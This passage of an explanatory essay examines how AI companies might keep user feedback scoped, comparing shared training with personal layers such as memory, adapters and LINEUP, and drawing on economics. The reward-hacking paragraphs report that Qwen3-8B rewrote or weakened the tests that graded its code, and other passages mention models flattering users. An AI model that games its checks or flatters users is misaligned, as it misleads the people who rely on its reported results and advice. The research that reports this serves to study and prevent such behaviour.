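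*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used routing to give one model several sets of abilities. Each sensitive subject, such as virology, gets its own module, which the operator can switch off for users who shouldn't have access to it. In a small test with children's stories, the model wrote about a topic almost as well as an ordinary model when that topic's module was on. With the module off, it did only as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. The method also closely matched separately trained models at sizes up to 5 billion parameters.

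In principle, a company could use such a module for ratings, so that votes on a playful personality would change only the module that runs when a user selects that personality. But Roland and colleagues also let data on the special subjects update the shared parameters some of the time, because this made the model more competent on those subjects, although it weakened the separation. A company that routed ratings this way would also have to choose between learning from them broadly and keeping their effects contained.

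*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to training on feedback. The researchers wanted a model to learn from a flawed reward without learning to exploit it. Qwen3-8B wrote code to solve arithmetic puzzles and got the reward if its code passed a test, which it could also rewrite. An automatic monitor flagged only one way of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped cheating that way and instead removed a rule from the test in about 26% of attempts.

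With routing, a flagged attempt kept its reward but updated only a removable adapter. Other attempts updated both this adapter and a permanent one. By the end of training, the model with both adapters cheated by replacing the test in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the removable adapter, the model almost never cheated, even in ways the monitor couldn't detect, and the share of puzzles it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they instead trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated in roughly 22% of attempts, so most of the reduction came from the routing.

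This is encouraging for feedback because the method worked even though the monitor's labels were incomplete, as labels for the scope of a rating would also be. However, Ward and colleagues could delete the adapter for everyone because cheating is undesirable everywhere. Only some users want playful answers, so the company would have to decide in each conversation whether to switch on the module for playfulness.

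In a simpler technique, inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way very rarely show the trait by default, though it remains in the model. After training on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious, models behaved normally with an ordinary prompt but misbehaved if told "You are evil". Some misbehaved even when told that they write secure code. The Nerdy prompt didn't limit the goblins to conversations that used it, perhaps because it asked for playfulness and never mentioned goblins.

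### A test for leakage

Whatever method a company uses, it can check whether a change stayed within its scope by comparing the model's behaviour before and after the update, both inside and outside that scope. OpenAI did a version of this with its goblin counts, and Stephan and colleagues' two scores are another. A fuller test would have four steps:

1. Write down the intended scope before training.
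2. Collect prompts inside it, just outside it, and far from it.
3. Answer them with the old model, the updated model, and a control model that received the same update without the feedback in question.
4. Compare the answers on the intended behaviour and on a broad set of others.

The control matters because training changes models for other reasons too. Hunter and colleagues found that models shifted in characteristic ways whichever trait they were trained on. The broad set of behaviours matters because a count of goblins would miss changes in other behaviours.

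Suppose a company trains on requests for shorter work emails. Compared with the control, work emails shrink from 200 words to 140, and all other answers shrink from 300 words to 285. The leakage ratio, which is the change outside the scope divided by the change inside it, is 15/60, or 25%. But if work emails make up only 5% of the model's answers, 83% of the words removed come from answers that nobody asked to shorten. The ratio also depends on how the change is measured. As percentages of the original lengths, the changes are 5% outside the scope and 30% inside it, which gives a ratio of about 17%. A company should therefore report the ratio, the change in each setting, and how common each setting is.

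An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If the update lengthened half of the other answers by 15 words and shortened the rest by 15, the average change would be zero. Stephan and colleagues avoided this by measuring the size of each change, regardless of direction. But this method counts random variation as leakage unless the company subtracts the variation between two answers from the same model.

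### The model's judgement of scope

Both C3PO and SLIFT use a language model to determine where feedback applies. Li and colleagues had a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, check SLIFT's labels on real conversations, and it agreed with 83% to 85% of them. Of 500 points labelled Fix, it classed 44 as optional refinements and 22 as unusable. At that rate, about one in eight of the points that changed the default behaviour should not have done so. The true rate could be higher, because the checker is from the same family as one of the two models it checked and may miss that model's mistakes.

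Other tests suggest that models are poor at recognising when a preference doesn't apply. *PairPref* (2026) gave eight models a user's preference and two situations, only one of which called for it. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of cases, and responded appropriately to both in at most 18%. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied messages to third parties, where some of a user's stored preferences would be out of place. The models that followed preferences most faithfully also misapplied them most often, and neither reasoning nor instructions to be selective fully solved the problem. In both tests, the models were given preferences rather than trained on them, but SLIFT and C3PO rely on the same kind of judgement to prepare their training data.

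Even perfect judgement about tasks would not resolve disagreements between users. The three users who wanted answers of different lengths could all type the same prompt, and any of those lengths could be valid. SLIFT would treat each of their requests as a refinement, but its Specialist receives only the task and the draft answer, so it would have to treat them alike. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user wants help with an email asking their manager for feedback. The Generalist's draft already meets every request, and the Specialist shortens it and adds bullet points so that a busy manager can scan it. Many people would welcome those changes, but the Specialist would also make them for someone who prefers a warmer, fuller email.

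The omission test can also make a disagreement about values look like a judgement about the task. For example, a poorer student might complain that an answer about how to pay for college left out the Pell Grant. If the model treats the grant as necessary to a fully valid answer, the complaint is a Fix, and everyone sees the information. Otherwise, the complaint is only a refinement, and the grant appears when something in the conversation suggests that the student might need it.

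## When should a preference stay in a personal layer?

The company can keep a preference for vegan recipes or shorter emails in a personal layer, which is anything that adapts the model to one user without changing it for others. This prevents one person's taste from making the model worse for other users, but it also prevents them from benefiting from that person's feedback.

### What each kind of layer stores

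The simplest layer is text the user writes. ChatGPT's custom instructions apply to every chat and can hold 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. Users can also choose between a default personality and six alternatives, such as Friendly, Efficient and Cynical, which change ChatGPT's style but not its abilities or safety rules. Separate controls adjust warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, as OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains.

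With memory, the product gathers the information itself. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists saved facts, past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a newer version that updates memories as time passes. A user can also confine memory to one project, so that a preference applies only there. Much of what these features store is ordinary text, so it can move between companies. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a Google tool that lets people paste their memories from another assistant into Gemini. Many people have a personal layer without having set one up, since Claude's memory is on by default on every personal plan, according to *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026).

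Research systems go further and store numbers that directly adjust the model. A private adapter is a set of these numbers trained only on one user's history. A user code is a much shorter list that adjusts components all users share.

| Layer | What it stores for one user | What everyone still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Text the user wrote | The model, including its skill at following instructions |
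| Personality | A choice from a menu | The model and its training for each personality |
| Memory | Facts and summaries from chats, files and apps | The model and its judgement of what is relevant |
| Private adapter | Millions of parameters | The frozen model underneath |
| User code | A few numbers, plus the history they came from | The model and a bank of learned adjustments |

Data in these layers can still be used for training. Unless the user opts out, OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as chats. It also uses people's custom instructions to teach the model to follow such instructions "without overdoing it". Everyone benefits if the model gets better at giving short answers on request, but the externality returns if it starts giving them to people who didn't ask.

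### How much of an adapter is personal

A company that trained a private adapter for every user would learn many of the same things repeatedly. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (LoRA is a common type of adapter). They trained adapters separately for many users and looked for directions in which one group's adapters tended to change the model. Out of about 4,000 directions, 32 accounted for 54% to 68% of the change in other users' adapters, compared with less than 1% for random directions. Directions learned from randomly regrouped data accounted for 14 to 21 percentage points less, which is still a large share, so only part of the overlap comes from patterns specific to real users.

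Their alternative, LINEUP, divides the work in three steps:

1. Training on many users produces a bank of 32 shared factors, each a small adjustment to the model.
2. A new user's history narrows the bank to the factors likely to suit that person, and the current request determines how to combine four of them.
3. A code of eight numbers, fitted to the user's history, makes a final correction.

The correction has the form

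new representation = old representation + a × V × c

where c is the user's code, V is a matrix that all users share, and a determines where in the text the correction applies. The factors and V stay fixed while the system fits c, so fitting one user's code changes nothing for anyone else.

Sui and colleagues tested LINEUP on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, with six tasks that required predicting what a particular person had chosen or written. It had the best average score on every measure. Three of the tasks show the pattern:

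| Method | Film tags, accuracy | News categories, accuracy | Product ratings, average error | Parameters fitted per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model only | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.221 | 0 |
| User's history added to the prompt | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.216 | 0 |
| Private adapter | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.181 | 4.19 million |
| LINEUP | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.152 | 8 |

A million private adapters of this size would take up about 8.4 terabytes. LINEUP would need less than 170 megabytes for the same users, including the shared factors but not the users' histories.

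The eight numbers contribute little by themselves. Without them, accuracy on film tags falls only from 64.5% to 63.4%. If the system also picks the candidate factors at random instead of using the user's history, accuracy falls to 49.7%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using that history to choose among adjustments learned from other people.

So LINEUP doesn't fully remove the externality. The people whose data trained the factors determined which adjustments are available, and a later user with a taste that none of them shared might get a poor fit. Sui and colleagues also trained the system separately for each task, and most tasks had only about 100 test users. They did not test whether eight numbers could represent what someone wants from a general chatbot.

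### The decentralisation theorem

Economists have studied a similar choice between national and local public services. In 1972 Wallace Oates set out what is now called the decentralisation theorem. It compares a central government that provides the same level of a service everywhere with local governments that each choose the best level for their own residents. Local choice is at least as good under three conditions:

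- Each area's choice affects only its own residents.
- Providing the service locally costs no more than providing it centrally.
- The central government would provide the same level everywhere.

Each area could choose the national level of service, so it departs from that level only when its residents gain, and nobody elsewhere loses. In *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, Wallis and Oates attribute the benefit to matching services to smaller groups with more similar tastes. A personal layer does this matching for a single user, the smallest possible group.

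All three conditions can fail for an AI model. When effects spill over to others, *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes the choice as a balance between two inefficiencies, the uniformity of central provision and the spillovers of local provision. Suppose users want the model to draft emails with different degrees of bluntness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the bluntness they want, and the people who receive the emails lose s for each unit of bluntness. Users who choose for themselves ignore the recipients, whereas the best shared setting takes them into account. Compared with the ideal setting for each user, the average extra loss is

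- with personal choice: s²/4
- with the best shared setting: the variance of users' tastes

If half of users want 0.4 and half want 0.8, the variance is 0.04. Personal choice is better when s is 0.2, because its loss is 0.01, but the shared setting is better when s is 0.6, because the loss from personal choice rises to 0.09.

Larger spillovers can also make local choice more attractive, though. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that this can happen when local governments would spend more on a service than the central government would, and the service also benefits people elsewhere.

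Keeping a preference in a personal layer can reduce accuracy because one person's ratings contain much less information than everyone's together. In the news task, with only one item of a user's history available, the private adapter reached 79.3% accuracy, barely above the shared model's 78.3%. LINEUP reached 80.6% because it had already learned from other people.

Economists have objected to the third condition, uniformity, because a central government could vary its services by region. A shared model can likewise vary its answers when the conversation shows what the user wants. A personal layer helps most with preferences that the conversation doesn't show, such as a dislike of long answers.

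These conditions suggest that a preference should stay personal if people disagree about it and its effects stay within the conversation. Feedback should change the shared model if it corrects an error or protects someone outside the conversation. If people disagree and the effects reach others, the company can set limits for everyone and let users choose within them.

### Four preferences put to the test

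| Preference | Do people disagree? | Do the effects stay within the conversation? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm or dry tone | Yes | Mostly | Personal layer |
| Correcting a wrong date | Not once someone has checked it | No, because others will ask the same question | Shared model |
| How to answer a political question | Yes about values, less about facts | Not entirely | Shared facts, with some personal choice of emphasis |
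| Help with finding a former partner's home | Yes | No | Shared limit |

Tone is the clearest case for a personal layer, but its effects depend on the task. A user who asks for blunt replies in a chat is the only person affected by them, but the same preference also affects the recipient when the model drafts an email. OpenAI's personalities already partly reflect this distinction, because they don't necessarily carry over to emails, code or other content that users ask ChatGPT to produce.

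A factual correction loses most of its value in a personal layer. If ChatGPT stores the right date only in one user's memory, everyone else has to discover the mistake separately. Memory can also contain a user's false belief, and if a company treated facts as preferences, the model would repeat the belief to that user.

**A political question** is harder because it is unclear how much should count as a spillover. What people read about immigration may affect how they vote, and their votes affect everyone. But a company that treated every such effect as a reason for central control could justify giving all its users the same political outlook. It makes more sense for the shared model to supply the facts and describe the main positions, and for the user to decide how much detail to get and which arguments to explore first.

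Whether to give a user the former partner's address can't be left to personal preference, because the person at risk has no say in the user's settings. But the test for harm to others has to distinguish endangering someone from offending them. If merely disapproving of what a user is told counted as harm, almost nothing would stay within a conversation, which is the conflict behind Sen's theorem.

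### Limits on what users can choose

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, proposed a way to combine shared limits with personal choice, at a time when ChatGPT did not yet offer personalisation of this kind. Their framework has three tiers:

1. **Immutable restrictions** cover content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence. The company that provides the model has to enforce them.
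2. **Optional restrictions and requirements** reflect the values of the model's provider or of a company that builds a product on it. For example, a company could require the model to present several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis.
3. **Tailored requirements** are each user's own preferences.

A lower tier can't override a higher one. A user could ask for a rude or sarcastic assistant, but a company could rule out a racist one. Kirk and colleagues suggest the model should mostly refuse requests that break a first-tier rule, but could respond to second-tier cases with a warning, an explanation or an offer of support.

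The framework determines who can overrule whom, but Kirk and colleagues do not specify which restrictions belong in each tier, beyond what the law already forbids. Most of the hard cases, including the political question, would therefore fall in the second tier, where companies would decide them. The framework also relies on companies acting in good faith or under regulation. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can adapt an openly released model without the second tier's restrictions.

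Kirk and colleagues warn that personalisation could itself produce externalities. If each person's model confirms what that person already believes, society could become more polarised, even though every user is satisfied with their own model. Limits on individual answers wouldn't prevent this, because each answer might be acceptable on its own.

### Flattery and isolation

A personal layer could keep one user's taste for flattery from affecting the answers others get, but that user would still be flattered, perhaps more persuasively. In the tests of 14 models described earlier, giving a model a profile of the user increased its inappropriate agreement. The effects can also reach the user's friends and family. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to act considerately in conflicts and, over time, less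 satisfied with human company.

Their own study, at Google DeepMind, tested personalisation by having 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions for one group, a profile based on a survey for another, and no personal information for a control group. People in the first two groups clearly noticed the personalisation.

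Personalisation made little difference to most outcomes. As the days passed, all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, at about the same rate. Personalisation did not make people regret more of what they had shared, or accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

There were some differences between the groups:

- **Sharing information:** the number of personal details people revealed rose faster with memory than in the control group, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate.
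- **Taking advice:** after the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice, and the survey group then largely caught up. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions about how to personalise may explain that group's reluctance.
- **Asking other people:** after five days, the control and memory groups were less comfortable seeking advice from friends, acquaintances and experts. The survey group's comfort with friends and experts stayed about the same.

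Comfort with human advice also fell among people whose chatbot had no information about them, so the last result is evidence against blaming personalisation for isolation. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that the conversations caused the decline.

The study could have missed a real risk for several reasons. Akbulut and colleagues designed it to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations and ended up with fewer people than planned, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. After a pilot in which the chatbot intensified emotional conversations, they instructed all versions not to do so, but a commercial product might not include that instruction. They also personalised the chatbots only through text in the prompt, and a private adapter trained for months on what one person rewards could behave quite differently.

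### How much each model should learn from other people

If every model learned only from its own user, people would lose the benefit of one another's corrections. If every model learned only from the population, people might begin to write alike. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of the second problem. It represents a person's writing style as a set of probabilities for linguistic features, such as certain words or sentence structures. People gradually adopt some of their AI model's style, and the company updates each person's model on what people write:

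new style of i's model = β × its old style + (1 − β) × [ρ × i's writing + (1 − ρ) × the population's average writing]

β sets how much of its old style the model keeps. ρ sets how far each model learns from its own user instead of the population. At ρ = 1, it learns only from that user, and at ρ = 0, all the models receive the same update.

Let λ be the strength with which people conform to their models, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If λ is below 1 and the same for everyone, then in the long run

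difference between two people's styles = (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) × difference between the styles they prefer

With λ at 0.8, people keep 20% of their original differences when ρ is 0 and all of them when ρ is 1. If a company mixed personal and population data equally, setting ρ to 0.5, people would keep only 33%, much less than the even split suggests. In simulations with 100 writers, the paper's measure of diversity rose from 0.057 at ρ = 0 to 0.171 at ρ = 1.

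Thejaswi and colleagues also examined how much people would choose to conform to one fixed, shared model. Writers in this version gain from sounding clear and standard, but they also want to keep their own style and stand out from others. If the weight on sounding standard is 3 and the other two weights are 1, each writer chooses a λ of 2/3, although total welfare is highest at 1/2. They conform too much because each ignores how their own distinctive style helps others stand out. At a λ of 1/2, diversity would be 2.25 times as high.

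This spillover comes from tone, which the test classed as mostly personal, but it is a reason for more personalisation rather than central control. If nobody cares about standing out, the spillover disappears and writing alike is just useful standardisation. The evidence is entirely theoretical. The simulations used invented writers, and the model covers style but not ideas.

The model also leaves out accuracy gains from other people's feedback, so it can't show which value of ρ is best overall. A company could choose different values for different kinds of feedback, with ρ close to 1 for style and close to 0 for checked facts. SLIFT's separate adapters for defaults and refinements could provide a structure for this, though everyone shares SLIFT's refinements.

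### People who never change the default

Personal layers that require users to choose a setting don't help people who never choose one. There appears to be no public figure for how many ChatGPT users keep the default personality, though only a small share of responses used the optional Nerdy personality. Everyone who keeps the default shares it, so the company still needs a rule for combining users' preferences when setting it.

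Personal layers can make that choice easier if the company changes whose ratings count. In the earlier example of three users and one answer length, leaving out the first user's ratings raised the total loss because that user got the wrong length. If the first user has a personal setting for terse answers, leaving out their ratings does them no harm, and the other two users' combined loss falls by 90%. When a default no longer applies to someone, the company should therefore stop counting their ratings on matters of taste towards it, but keep using their factual corrections.

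Some people also can't state the preference that would help them. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't write an instruction asking about it. Memory might help if the student mentioned in an earlier chat that money was short. Otherwise, whether the student hears about the grant depends on the model's default behavior.
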